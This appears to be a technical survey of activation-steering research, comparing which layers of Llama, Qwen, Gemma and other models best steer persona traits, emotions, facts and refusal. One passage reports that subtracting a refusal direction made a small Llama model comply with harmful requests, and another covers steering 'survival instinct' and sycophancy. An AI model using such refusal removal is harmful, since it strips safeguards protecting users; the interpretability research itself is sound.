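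The probe's failure may seem odd, since a probe is built to find the trait. But a probe looks for the direction that best separates two groups, and this can differ greatly from the direction in which the groups are far apart. Suppose trait and opposite answers differ on average by $(2,1)$, and that within each group the first coordinate has a variance of 100 and the second a variance of 1. The best linear classifier for two such groups (with normally distributed activations) divides each difference by the variance:

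$$w\propto\left(\tfrac{2}{100},\tfrac{1}{1}\right)=(0.02,\,1)$$

The classifier gives almost no weight to the first coordinate because it is noisy, even though most of the change between the groups is in that coordinate. The cosine similarity between $w$ and $(2,1)$ is only 0.46, so steering along $w$ mostly pushes in directions other than that of the average change. It is unknown whether this happened in the Llama models, but the example shows how the layer where a probe peaks can be a good place to steer even if the probe itself is a poor steering vector.

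### Whether each trait has its own best layer

Studies that fix one layer for all traits assume that the answer is no. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, argue against this and propose a method that chooses a layer for each trait and another for each prompt. They tested it on Llama 3 8B and on Ministral 8B. It works as follows:

1. They compute a difference of means for each Big Five trait at every layer, from texts labelled as high or low in the trait.
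2. They combine the directions from all layers into one weighted average per trait, with more weight on layers that separate high from low well, and project it onto a small space that the five traits share. The model then receives the same direction whichever layer they steer.
3. They find a fixed layer for each trait before any real use. For this they run neutral prompts, add a tiny amount of the direction at one layer, and measure how much the model's prediction for the next token changes. The layer with the highest score becomes the trait's fixed layer.
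4. When a real prompt arrives, they repeat a simpler version of this test and pick the layer at which steering changes the logits most for that prompt.
5. They steer at both layers at once, with a weight of 0.8 on the fixed layer and 0.2 on the prompt's own layer.

The score in step 3 for layer $\ell$ and trait $c$ combines three measurements:

$$S(\ell,c)=\lambda_1\,\lVert p_{\ell}-p_0\rVert_2+\lambda_2\,\mathrm{KL}(p_0\,\Vert\,p_{\ell})+\lambda_3\,\phi$$

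The next-token probabilities are $p_0$ without steering and $p_\ell$ with it. The first term is the plain distance between $p_0$ and $p_\ell$. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is most sensitive to changes in tokens to which the model gave high probability. The last term, $\phi$, is how often the most likely token changes. The weights $\lambda$ are the same for all traits.

None of these terms measures the trait. A layer would be chosen if steering it greatly disturbed the next word, whether or not the answer became more extraverted. The method uses the trait only to define the steering direction. It finds the layers where the output is most sensitive to that direction and assumes that the trait also responds best there. Bhandari and colleagues use a judge only later, when they set the steering strength and evaluate the answers.

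With the full method, the gap between high and low steering in Llama 3 8B averaged 2.64 points on a five-point scale, ranging from 1.2 for openness to 3.2 for agreeableness. The gaps shrank when Bhandari and colleagues steered only at the layer chosen for each prompt, which suggests that most of the effect comes from the fixed layer. They did not report results for the fixed layer alone, so it is unclear whether the per-prompt layer adds anything. They also did not test whether using each trait's own layer is enough of an improvement over one good layer for all five to justify choosing them separately.

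Other experiments suggest that the best layer does vary with the trait, but usually only slightly. Chen and colleagues searched every fourth layer. They recommended layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B for evil and sycophancy and layer 16 for hallucination, but layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B for all the traits. Raj's chosen layers for seven behaviours span three layers in most of the models and five in Llama 3.1. Feng and colleagues found the same best layer for every trait pole whose score had room to change, but they tested layers five apart, so they could not have detected a shift of one or two layers.

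The spread is much wider for surface features of text. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) lists the layers it used to steer models towards formatting instructions. For answers entirely in capital letters, the layer was 29 of 32 in Mistral 7B (0.91) but 12 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B (0.46). For answers in lowercase, it was 19 in Mistral (0.59) and 18 in Gemma (0.69). Many of the other entries are exactly half the model's depth, which looks like a default rather than the result of a search. Still, the wide range for capital letters suggests that the middle layers, though a good choice for character traits, may not suit everything that steering can change.

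### Three attention heads at one layer

Izawa and colleagues extracted persona vectors separately from the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the residual stream itself to find which part of the model adds the persona to the stream. Attention in each layer has several heads that work in parallel. Each head gathers information from earlier tokens in its own way, and the layer adds up their outputs.

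In the early layers, the persona's direction in the residual stream changed gradually. It then turned sharply after the attention block of one layer, layer 20 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 14 in Llama 3.1 8B, and stayed almost constant to the end. Adding each block's persona vector to that block's output raised the trait substantially only at these attention layers (layer 19 for hallucination in Qwen). Steering MLP outputs did very little at any layer.

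They then divided the effect among the heads. If $u_i$ is head $i$'s part of the persona vector at that layer and $u=\sum_i u_i$ is the whole attention block's vector, the head's contribution is

$$s_i=\langle u_i,u\rangle$$

The contributions of all heads add up to $\lVert u\rVert^2$, so each head's score is the amount it adds to the vector's squared length. A head whose part points against the others gets a negative score. In each model, three heads stood out for all six personas: heads 3, 5 and 28 of 28 in Qwen's layer 20, and heads 24, 30 and 32 of 32 in Llama's layer 14. Izawa and colleagues call these Style Modulation Heads. Steering any one of them alone raised trait scores, and heads with higher contributions tended to have larger effects.

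Izawa and colleagues also tested the claim by ablation. They used system prompts to instruct Qwen to show the trait, then set the outputs of its high-scoring heads to zero, starting with those at layer 20 and continuing with layers 15 and 19. Trait scores dropped sharply, while coherence and MMLU scores held steady. Removing random heads, or the high-scoring heads of layers 24 and 18, had little effect. The model therefore uses the high-scoring heads of layers 20, 15 and 19 when it follows an instruction to adopt a persona.

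The ablation also shows that attributing the effect to one layer is a simplification, at least for Qwen. Izawa and colleagues included layers 15 and 19 because steering there had also amplified traits noticeably, though less than at layer 20.

These heads partly explain why steering works in a narrow band of layers. The persona direction reaches its final form only after the heads write their output, and a vector added to the stream just after that point closely imitates what the heads would have added. This fits the stream results in Qwen well. Feng and colleagues found a modest effect at layer 15 and a large one at layer 20. In Llama the heads are at layer 14, and Chen and colleagues recommend layer 16, the next layer they tested, since they tried only every fourth layer. The heads cannot explain why steering weakens again at layer 25 of Qwen, where the direction is the same as at layer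 20. That decline depends on what the later layers do with the added vector.

Steering the heads directly also did less damage to coherence than steering the residual stream. Izawa and colleagues measured the highest average trait score each method could reach while coherence stayed at 80 or above. For humour in Qwen, the score was 17.8 when they steered the stream at the end of the layer, 29.6 just after attention, and 60.7 when they steered the three heads. Steering the heads gave the highest score in 11 of 12 comparisons in Qwen and 9 of 12 in Llama.

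Cui and Chen had found that steering was strongest and most stable in the residual stream, ahead of a layer's attention or MLP output. They measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions, which would miss most of the damage to longer text, and they did not test single heads. The two results are compatible if steering the residual stream has the largest effect on the trait and steering heads does the least damage to the text.

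### What "middle layers" means in numbers

The table converts the best layers to relative depth. It counts layers from 1, so Raj's layer numbers are one higher here than in the original.

| Model (layers) | Source | Target of steering | Best layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B (16) | Minder and colleagues | Fine-tuning differences | 8 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3 1.7B (28) | Minder and colleagues | Fine-tuning differences | 14 | 0.50 |
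| Llama 3.2 3B (28) | *Steer Like the LLM* | Evil, sycophancy, hallucination | 16 | 0.57 |
| Llama 2 7B (32) | Raj | Seven behaviours | 12–14 | 0.38–0.44 |
| Mistral 7B (32) | Raj | Seven behaviours | 14–16 | 0.44–0.50 |
| Three 7–8B models (32) | Cui and Chen | Bias, morality, alignment | about 14 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (32) | Raj | Seven behaviours | 13–17 | 0.41–0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (32) | Chen and colleagues | Personas | 16 | 0.50 |
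| Llama 3.1 8B (32) | Izawa and colleagues | Personas, at the attention output | 14 | 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (28) | Raj | Seven behaviours | 18–20 | 0.64–0.71 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (28) | Feng and colleagues | Big Five | 20 | 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (28) | Chen and colleagues | Personas | 20 (hallucination 16) | 0.71 (0.57) |
| Qwen2.5-7B (28) | Izawa and colleagues | Personas, at the attention output | 20 (hallucination 19) | 0.71 (0.68) |

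The best layers for steering lie between 38% and 71% of the model's depth, so "middle" can refer to about ten layers in a 32-layer model. The peaks within a single model are much narrower than this range.

The rows are not all independent. *Steer Like the LLM* uses the same layers as Chen and colleagues for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, so those choices probably come from their recommendations. Its layer 16 for the 3B model may have been carried over from the 8B model. The rows for the two smallest models come from tests at only four depths, so the true peak for each could be well above or below 0.5.

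Most of the spread comes from differences between model families. In Llama and Mistral models with 32 layers, the best layers lie at relative depths between 0.38 and 0.53. In Qwen2.5-7B, nearly all of them lie between 0.64 and 0.71, and four studies with different vectors and scoring methods agree on this. No simple rule fits both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The best layer for personas is layer 20 in Qwen and layers 14 to 16 in Llama. The relative depths differ by more than 0.2, and 8 layers remain before the output in Qwen, compared with 16 to 18 in Llama.

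The middle layer is a sensible first guess for where to steer a small Llama model, but a worse one for Qwen2.5-7B. The middle of that model is layer 14, and Feng and colleagues got only about a third as much gain from steering at layer 15 as at layer 20.

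## Why steering fails too early or too late

When Feng and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-7B towards Big Five traits, steering had almost no effect at layer 5, the largest effect at layer 20, and a much weaker one at layer 25. An added vector can change an answer only if later layers respond to it or it reaches the output directly, and both depend on the layer where it is added. The earliest layers do not yet represent the trait, so a direction extracted there mostly reflects the wording of the prompts. Somewhat later, a probe can detect the trait, but the following layers do not yet use it in that form. Steering works best once the direction matches what later layers use. Near the output, too few layers remain to turn the direction into different sentences. The evidence for these stages comes mostly from qualities other than personality, such as emotion, empathy and factual knowledge.

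### Readable but not yet in use

Okamoto and Sarti (2026), in *Encoded Early, Used Late*, studied whether Llama 3.3 70B tracks its conversation partner's expertise. The model played both sides of 28 dialogues in which two people plan a research project. The characters ranged from a high-school student to a professor, and none stated any credentials. Just before the model's next turn, a probe predicted the partner's level best at layer 8 of 80, with 79% accuracy against 25% for guessing. By layer 40, its accuracy was close to chance.

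To find out where the model uses this information, they took pairs of dialogues that differed only in one participant's expertise. They added the difference between the two activations to one dialogue (the target) at layer $L$, let the model run on, and measured at the last layer how far a probe's estimate had moved towards the other dialogue (the source):

$$E(L)=\frac{p_{\text{patched}}-p_{\text{target}}}{p_{\text{source}}-p_{\text{target}}}$$

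Here $p$ is the probe's confidence in the source's expertise level. The measure is 1 if the whole difference reached the last layer and 0 if none of it did. It was 0.01 at layer 8, 0.86 at layer 36, and above 0.90 from layer 40 onwards. Expertise was easiest to read at layer 8, where changing it had almost no effect on the last layer.

This is good evidence that steering fails in early layers, but it cannot show that steering fails in late ones. $E$ is about 1 by construction when the patch and the readout are at the same layer, so it will be high near the output whether or not the model's words change. The readout is also unreliable, because the probe predicts expertise barely better than chance on new dialogues at that depth. Comparing the final activations with and without the patch, which doesn't require a probe, showed a similar rise from layer 8 to layer 32.

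The effect of steering at an early layer may also fade before it reaches the output. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering at a single layer, chosen because probes worked well there, did not change the model's behaviour. Probes detected the effect at that layer but not a few layers later. When the researchers steered a range of layers instead, the effect lasted to the output. They attribute the fading to self-repair, in which later layers compensate for a disturbance. The choice of direction may also have contributed, since they steered along probe weights, which are often poor steering vectors.

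*Detection ≠ Reliable Control* (Jisun, 2026) found a similar difference between two layers of Llama 3.1 8B. The study extracted a direction for affective empathy, or responding to someone with matching feeling. After a correction for surface wording, the direction separated high-empathy from low-empathy texts best at layer 5, but steering there barely changed the model's output. Without the correction, layer 10 was best, and steering there raised a classifier's empathy score by 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 2. This increase was only 8% of the gap between the model's ordinary replies to emotional and neutral prompts. The largest effect in the study, in Qwen2.5-7B, covered 26% of the gap.

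Layer depth alone does not determine whether a direction that a probe can read will also steer behaviour. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) compared two directions from the same layer whose probes fitted equally well, and found that only one had a causal effect on behaviour.

### Too close to the output

The clearest evidence that steering fails in both early and late layers comes from work on emotion. In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a model for text, audio and images whose language part has the same number of layers and hidden size as Qwen2.5-7B. They added directions for joy, anger and sadness at each of the 28 layers in turn, and a separate classifier judged the emotion of the resulting text. The effect was near zero at layers 0 to 5 and 25 to 27. It peaked at layer 17 for anger,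 18 for joy and 20 for sadness, close to where Feng and colleagues found the peak for the Big Five. Steering toward joy had the largest effect, raising the classifier's probability by 0.19. The peak for sadness is much less certain because the gain was only 0.04.

Wang and colleagues then used the logit lens, which applies the model's last step directly to an activation from an earlier layer, skipping the layers in between, to rank the possible next tokens at every layer. The word for the target emotion ranked around 10,000th up to layer 22 and jumped close to the top at layer 23. They conclude that steering works when the emotion is already stable in the residual stream but the choice of words is not yet fixed. At layer 27, where their probe was most accurate, adding the joy direction had no more effect than adding a random one.

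The paper's headline figure, a 26-fold difference between good and bad layers, comes from comparing simultaneous steering at four layers with steering at layer 27 alone. The difference between single layers is about 7-fold (0.15 at layer 18 against 0.02), and the confidence interval for layer 18 just includes zero in that smaller test.

Wang and colleagues also tried to predict the best layer from two requirements, that the emotion be readable and that enough layers remain:

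$$\text{steer}(L)\propto\max(0,\ \text{probe}(L)-\theta)\times\max(0,\ L_{\max}-L-\tau)$$

The constant $\theta$ is the probe accuracy needed before steering can work, and $\tau$ is the number of final layers in which steering is too late to work. Both were fitted separately for each of three models. The formula correctly predicted layer 20 for Qwen, and it predicted layer 16 instead of 15 for Phi-4-Multimodal. These results are weak evidence because two constants were adjusted to match one peak in each model. For the third model, MiniCPM-o, the formula predicted layer 10, but the measured peak was layer 19. No choice of constants could have fixed this, because probe accuracy in that model peaked at layer 10. After that layer, the readability term cannot exceed its earlier value, and the other term only shrinks. The measured peak is itself doubtful, because steering MiniCPM-o towards joy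 at four layers together had no clear effect.

A steering vector added at a late layer can still affect the output directly, but this direct effect makes the same few words more likely at every token, regardless of context. A character trait mostly shows in how whole sentences are written, which is probably why late steering tends to either do very little or, at high strength, make the text incoherent.

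Which tokens receive the vector can also matter. *Line of Sight* (2025) reports that steering a vision-language model at its image tokens has less effect in deeper layers. Erasing those tokens did severe damage in early layers and far less from about halfway up, which suggests that later layers take little further information from them. A persona vector added only to the prompt could lose its effect in later layers for the same reason, whereas one added at each generated token would not.

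### The Linear Accessibility Profile

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) proposes the Linear Accessibility Profile, which computes three numbers for each layer to predict a good steering layer without a sweep.

The most important is the accuracy of the logit lens on prompts with a known one-token answer, such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday," followed by "Thursday":

$$A_{\text{lin}}(\ell)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\!\left[\arg\max_v\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell^{(i)})\big)_v=t_i\right]$$

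$W_U$ is the matrix that turns the final residual stream into a score for every token $v$, $\mathrm{Norm}$ is the model's final normalisation, and $t_i$ is the right answer to prompt $i$. $A_{\text{lin}}$ is the share of prompts for which the layer's activation would produce the right answer if the model stopped there. Computing it requires no training.

The probe gap compares this with a nonlinear probe. Billa trains a small network to correct the activation before the same output step, and calls the accuracy $A_{\text{mlp}}$:

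$$\Delta(\ell)=A_{\text{mlp}}(\ell)-A_{\text{lin}}(\ell)$$

A large gap means that the answer can be recovered from the layer but does not line up with the output.

Perturbation sensitivity measures how much later layers magnify a small random push:

$$\lambda(\ell)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\lVert f(h_\ell+\alpha\epsilon_k)-f(h_\ell)\rVert}{\alpha},\qquad \alpha=0.01\,\lVert h_\ell\rVert$$

Here $f$ is the rest of the model from layer $\ell$ to the token scores, and the $\epsilon_k$ are ten random unit vectors. Where $\lambda$ is high, the effect of a steering vector is hard to predict.

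The two accuracies define three regimes:

| $A_{\text{mlp}}$ | $A_{\text{lin}}$ | Interpretation | Adding a difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | The layer does not represent the concept yet | Fails, as would any other method |
| High | Low | The concept is present but not lined up with the output | Fails, though nonlinear methods might work |
| High | High | The concept is lined up with the output | Works |

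For simple arithmetic in Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, $A_{\text{mlp}}$ was already 0.88 at layer 18 (counting from 0), while $A_{\text{lin}}$ was 0. $A_{\text{lin}}$ rose to 0.26 at layer 21 and peaked at 0.69 at layer 23. In "Monday, Tuesday" sequences, $A_{\text{mlp}}$ passed 0.5 at layer 1, but $A_{\text{lin}}$ did not pass 0.1 until layer 19. The nonlinear probe may have succeeded so early because it learned that "Wednesday" goes with "Thursday" and looked up the answer itself, so a high $A_{\text{mlp}}$ does not prove that the model has worked out the answer.

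Billa tested the prediction on 24 pairs of concepts, such as Europe and Asia or hot and cold, and measured steering by how much the probability of the target word rose. Across five models from Pythia 2.8B to Llama 3.1 8B, a concept's peak $A_{\text{lin}}$ correlated with its largest steering effect at 0.86 to 0.91. Much of this correlation comes from concepts where both numbers are near zero. Among concepts with a peak $A_{\text{lin}}$ above 0.1, the correlation was still 0.84 to 0.93 in Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen models, but only about 0.5 in Pythia 2.8B and Gemma 2 2B. Both quantities also rise with depth, which inflates the correlation across layers within a concept. Controlling for layer number reduced that correlation from 0.78 to 0.51 in Gemma.

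A trained linear probe was a much poorer guide to the best steering layer. Its accuracy exceeded 93% at every layer of Gemma 2 2B, including early layers where steering had no effect. For sequences, steering at the probe's best layer raised the target's probability by 0.004, against 0.350 at the best layer for steering. The probe seems to have separated prompts with the target answer from all the others. For sequences, 10 prompts had the target answer and 423 did not, so always guessing "other" would have been right 98% of the time, which makes the probe's accuracy less impressive. In arithmetic, where the groups were more balanced, the probe's best layer gave most of the available effect (0.113 against 0.130).

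Billa also compared five sizes of Pythia, a family of models from one developer:

| Pythia model | 160M | 410M | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts counted as steerable, of 23 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Mean peak $A_{\text{lin}}$ | 0.055 | 0.075 | 0.087 | 0.111 | 0.118 |
| Mean rise in target probability | 0.011 | 0.038 | 0.022 | 0.030 | 0.037 |
| Correlation of $A_{\text{lin}}$ with steering effect | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

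"Steerable" here means a peak $A_{\text{lin}}$ above 0.1, so the increase in the count from 5 to 9 is a prediction, not a count of successful steering. The measured effect roughly triples from the smallest model to the largest, but nearly all of that increase happens between 160M and 410M, with no clear trend after that. The comparison is some evidence that larger models align more concepts with their output, but only weak evidence that they are easier to steer. It covers only peak values, so it doesn't show whether the best layer changes with model size.

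### Whether a trait behaves like a fact

Steering factual answers works best at late layers. In all four transformer models that Billa examined most closely, $A_{\text{lin}}$ stayed at zero for the first 70 to 80% of the depth and rose sharply in the last quarter. Steering prompts about London towards "Paris" worked at layer 22 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B and at layer 13 of 16 in a small OLMo 2 model, but had no effect at the middle layer of either model.

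Persona traits respond best to steering at earlier layers than facts do. In Qwen2.5-7B, $A_{\text{lin}}$ for facts peaks at layers 25 and 26, where steering the Big Five has already lost most of its effect. Emotion steering also worked best at earlier layers, 17 to 20, where the emotion's name still ranked around 10,000th in the logit lens. $A_{\text{lin}}$ for that word would have been zero at those layers, so choosing layers by $A_{\text{lin}}$ would have ruled them out.

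The difference probably comes from what steering has to achieve. Billa explains the success of $A_{\text{lin}}$ with the approximation $C(h_\ell+d)\approx C(h_\ell)+C(d)$, where $C$ is the model's output step and $d$ is the steering vector. This treats the vector as if it passed straight to the output, which is reasonable for a one-word answer such as "Paris" because the vector only has to make that word more likely. But a warm answer differs from a cold one in many small ways that depend on the context, and later layers have to compute them.

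Refusal is the closest case to a persona trait in Billa's study, and steering at the middle layer works for it. In Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, subtracting the refusal direction had a strong effect from layer 8 to layer 15. At layer 13 it made the model comply with harmful requests, and at layer 0 it changed nothing. Because refusal has no single correct next token, Billa did not use $A_{\text{lin}}$ and instead measured how well the direction separated harmful from harmless prompts. This measure is close to the linear readability that was misleading for facts. Here it correlated well with the effect of steering (0.945 over eight layers), though at layers 0 to 2 it was already 65 to 88% while steering had no effect.

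Traits therefore resemble refusal and emotion much more than facts. The general lesson about probes applies to traits, but the recommendation to steer where $A_{\text{lin}}$ is highest does not. Billa suggests extending the measure to answers of several tokens, for instance by averaging it over each step, but has not tested this systematically.

### Activation length and steering dose

The norm of the residual stream also grows with depth, so a steering vector of fixed size is smaller relative to the activations in later layers. *Angular Steering* (2025) found exponential growth in all the models it tested, at rates that differed even within one model family. In Qwen2.5-7B, *Selective Steering* (2026) found that the norm grew rapidly in the early layers, stayed stable in the middle and rose steeply near the output.

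The length of the residual stream vector matters because each attention and MLP block normalises its input. The block therefore responds to the size of the push relative to the stream, $\alpha/\lVert h_\ell\rVert$, and not to $\alpha$ alone. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) found that steering vectors trained for layers 23 and 24 of Qwen2.5-Math-7B did worse than their neighbours, and traced the problem to this normalisation. Adding the layer-24 vector just after the next layer's input normalisation removed most of the performance gap.

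*Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments that steered Gemma 2 models with feature directions from a sparse autoencoder. In Gemma 2 2B, the typical length of the residual stream was about 75 at layer 22 and about 188 at layer 24. A vector of length 15 added at layer 22 would be 20% of the stream's length and would turn the activation by about 11 degrees. At layer 24, the same vector would be 8% of the stream's length and would turn the activation by less than 5 degrees. A sweep across layers at fixed strength would therefore make layer 24 look worse even if it were equally good for steering. Keeping the push at 20% there would take a vector of length 38.

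Steering can also fail because the push is too strong. Khan and colleagues report that text collapsed at layer 24, and they attribute this to a fixed range of coefficients that applied about 2.5 times more force there. Their published equation adds only the coefficient times the direction, so this explanation only makes sense if their code also multiplied by the stream's length. In that case the push relative to the stream was the same at both layers, and text still broke down more easily at layer 24. Large pushes can move activations outside the range that later layers met in training, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) offers this as one reason for incoherent output. Steering near the output may also leave the model less room to recover. When Jisun steered Gemma 2 9B at layer 40 of 42, the text was coherent at a strength of 4 and collapsed into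 repetition at 8.

A fixed range of strengths can also distort comparisons between model sizes. Khan and colleagues recorded the smallest coefficient at which each feature raised the refusal rate by 10 percentage points, up to a maximum of 20:

| Gemma 2 model | Layer | Relative depth | Features that never reached the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 20 | 0.77 | 12% |
| 2B | 22 | 0.85 | 27% |
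| 9B | 20 | 0.48 | 3% |
| 9B | 36 | 0.86 | 46% |

The 9B model looks easier to steer when compared at the same layer number, but harder at nearly the same relative depth. Many features that failed at layer 36 responded to a strong push in the opposite direction, so the range of positive steering strengths was probably too narrow for that layer. These results all concern refusal, which the study detected using keywords that caught only 57.5% of refusals in a check.

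Steering strength does not fully explain why steering fails in early and late layers. Wang and colleagues scaled every steering vector to 12% of the residual stream's norm and still found almost no effect at either end of the model. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 9B, Jisun tripled the strength from 8 to 24, but the gain in affective empathy never exceeded 0.05. Feng and colleagues did not rescale their vectors, so strength might explain part of the drop at layer 25 in Qwen2.5-7B, but the emotion results in a model of the same shape suggest that it does not explain most of it.

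### Late directions that carry the answer format

A late direction can also appear to work because it carries an answer's letter rather than its meaning. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, extracted directions from multiple-choice questions about social norms, in which A meant taboo, B normal and C expected. The direction from "taboo" to "expected" should make a model judge behaviour more favourably, but during extraction it also pointed from the letter A to the letter C. To separate the two, they kept the direction fixed and changed the key, for example to A for expected, B for taboo and C for normal. Steering should now favour A if the direction carries the meaning, but still favour C if it carries the letter.

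They rescaled the directions to equal length, then did this with all five alternative keys at four depths in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The table gives the average shift in probability towards the old letter and towards the intended meaning. The paper reports the letter effect and its lead over the meaning effect, so the last column is the letter effect minus that lead.

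| Relative depth | Shift towards the old letter | Shift towards the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.065 | 0.126 |
| 0.625 | 0.130 | 0.032 |
| 0.75 | 0.215 | −0.021 |
| 0.875 | 0.160 | −0.048 |

At the middle layer, the direction mostly encoded the judgement. From 75% of the depth, it mostly encoded the answer letter, and steering no longer shifted the model towards the intended judgement. This change is not visible under the original key, where the letter and the meaning agree. Gao and colleagues also isolated the part of the direction that most affects the choice between letters. It held 15.4% of the direction's squared length and produced 96.3% of the letter effect, while the rest produced about 1%. When they extracted the direction at the end of the scenario, before the model had seen the answer options, the letter effect fell by 98%.

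The pattern has exceptions. Qwen followed the meaning more than the letter in a broader test at 75% depth, which also replaced the letters with X/Y/Z or 1/2/3 and shuffled the rows. All four models did the same on average in a separate set of moral judgements. But for that set, Gao and colleagues steered Llama, Mistral and Gemma at around the middle layer instead of at 75% depth, so the different result may come from the depth rather than the task.

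Most persona vectors average over the tokens of a written answer, which contains no answer letters, so this exact problem should not affect them. The risk is greater for studies that use multiple choice to extract or score vectors. Gao and colleagues tested published directions in Llama 2 on both multiple-choice questions and written answers. The refusal direction strongly shifted multiple-choice scores but did not change written answers. The sycophancy direction made written answers more sycophantic without raising the multiple-choice score.

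Sweeps based on fixed answers, like those of Raj and of Cui and Chen, could therefore place the best layer too late or overstate its effect. Cui and Chen's best layer lies below the range where letters took over. Raj's layers for Qwen2.5-7B lie close to that range, but studies that scored written answers found their strongest effects in the same part of the model, so Raj's result holds up.

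## How the best layer moves in deeper models

Most layer sweeps that score a trait use models with 28 or 32 layers. A 70B model has 80 layers, and sweeping it takes far more computing, so researchers often reuse a layer that worked in a smaller model.

### Three rules for carrying a layer over

Suppose the best layer is $\ell$ in a model with $L$ layers, and the deeper model has $L'$. Three simple rules give the matching layer $\ell'$:

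$$\ell'=\ell \qquad\qquad \ell'=\ell\cdot\frac{L'}{L} \qquad\qquad \ell'=L'-(L-\ell)$$

The first keeps the index, the second the relative depth, and the third the distance from the output.

Feng and colleagues found the strongest Big Five steering in Qwen2.5-7B at layer 20 of 28. In an 80-layer model, the corresponding layer is 20 if the layer number stays the same, about 57 if the relative depth stays the same, or 72 if the distance from the last layer stays the same. These layers are at relative depths of 0.25, 0.71 and 0.90. Raj numbers layers from 0 and divides by $L-1$ instead of $L$, which moves the middle answer by only about half a layer.

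The rules give clearly different layers only when the two models differ a lot in depth. Layer 20 of a 28-layer model corresponds to layer 20, 23 or 24 of a 32-layer model, depending on the rule, and a sweep that tests every fourth or fifth layer can't distinguish these. Comparisons among 7B and 8B models therefore provide almost no evidence about which rule is right.

### Llama 2 at 7B, 13B and 70B

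The Llama 2 chat models suit the test better because they come from one developer and have 32, 40 and 80 layers. Panickssery and colleagues (2023) tested every layer of the 7B and 13B models for seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and survival instinct. At each layer they added the behaviour's direction with multipliers of 1 and −1 and measured the effect on 50 held-out multiple-choice questions. The effect peaked around layer 13 in the 7B model, and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13B model.

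Starting from the smaller model's best layer, 13 of 32, the three rules predict layers 13, 16 and 21 in the 13B model. The observed peak lies between the first two and at least six layers before the third. It also seems fairly flat. Panickssery and colleagues steered the 13B model at layer 13 when they combined steering with system prompts, and this still raised six of the seven behaviours when there was no system prompt. For example, the average probability of the answer showing survival instinct rose from 0.35 to 0.63. The exception was sycophancy, which fell from 0.63 to 0.60.

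Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to 70B in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, but only for refusal. They used the same kind of multiple-choice question and steered one layer at a time in all three models. The effect peaked at about 0.4 of the layer count, which is around layer 13 in the 7B model, 16 in the 13B model and 32 in the 70B model. For the 70B model, the three rules predict layers 13, 32 or 33, and 61. This is the clearest result in favour of relative depth. The match may be looser than it looks, because the paper reports the peaks as one rounded fraction. Anything from 0.35 to 0.44 would round to 0.4, which covers layers 28 to 35 in an 80-layer model.

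Ali and colleagues also compared the layer where adding the direction worked best with the layer where subtracting it did. The two were two layers apart in the 7B model, one apart in the 13B model, and the same in the 70B model. They suggest that larger models lay out their features more finely, so that each can be matched to its own best layer. A change of two layers in one behaviour is weak evidence for this. It is also smaller than the variation between inputs that *Where to Steer* (2026) reports for Llama 2 7B Chat, where the best layer for an individual input was on average 3.8 layers away from the best fixed layer.

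The effect itself shrank with size. Ali and colleagues fitted a curve to the peak effect $y$ as a function of parameter count $x$:

$$y=0.081+2.4\,e^{-0.42x}$$

If $x$ is in billions, which the paper doesn't specify, the curve gives 0.21 at 7B, 0.09 at 13B and 0.08 at 70B. Ali and colleagues suspect that a longer chain of later computation overwhelms the added vector. The curve fits this explanation badly, because most of the drop comes between 7B and 13B, which differ by eight layers, and almost none between 13B and 70B, where the number of layers doubles. A curve with three constants can usually be made to pass through three points, so the fit doesn't show that the relationship is exponential.

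The steering vectors may also have been smaller relative to the residual stream in the larger models, because Ali and colleagues set each vector's length from the directions themselves and not from the stream. Unless that relative size is known for each model, a smaller effect could mean either that large models are harder to steer or that they were steered less strongly. A ceiling effect could also contribute, because a model that already picks the refusing answer most of the time has little room to pick it more often.

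### Newer models with 64 and 80 layers

For traits closer to character, the best layer-by-layer evidence in large models comes from Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. They used system prompts to instruct Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6-27B to hide their mistakes or dismiss people's feelings, then steered the models back towards honesty or compassion. A judge model scored the written answers. The researchers defined the best setting as the one with the highest trait score among those that kept at least 90% of the coherence of an unsteered model with a benign prompt.

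In Llama 3.3 70B, the best layers ranged from 23 to 32 of 80, or 29% to 40% of the depth. Honesty peaked around layer 26 and compassion at layer 29. In Qwen3.6-27B, every best setting for these two traits was at layer 32 of 64, or 50%, whether the researchers steered all tokens or only those of the response. Steering only the response had a weaker effect.

Chen and colleagues recommended layer 16 of 32 for personas in Llama 3.1 8B. Keeping the same index, the same relative depth or the same distance from the last layer gives layer 16, 40 or 64 in a 70B model. The best layers for honesty and compassion again lie between the first two. The same rules move layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B to layer 20, 46 or 56 in a 64-layer model, and the observed layer, 32, is also between the first two. Both comparisons are rough because they involve different traits, prompts and ways of building the direction, and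 the second is especially rough because it also spans several generations of Qwen models.

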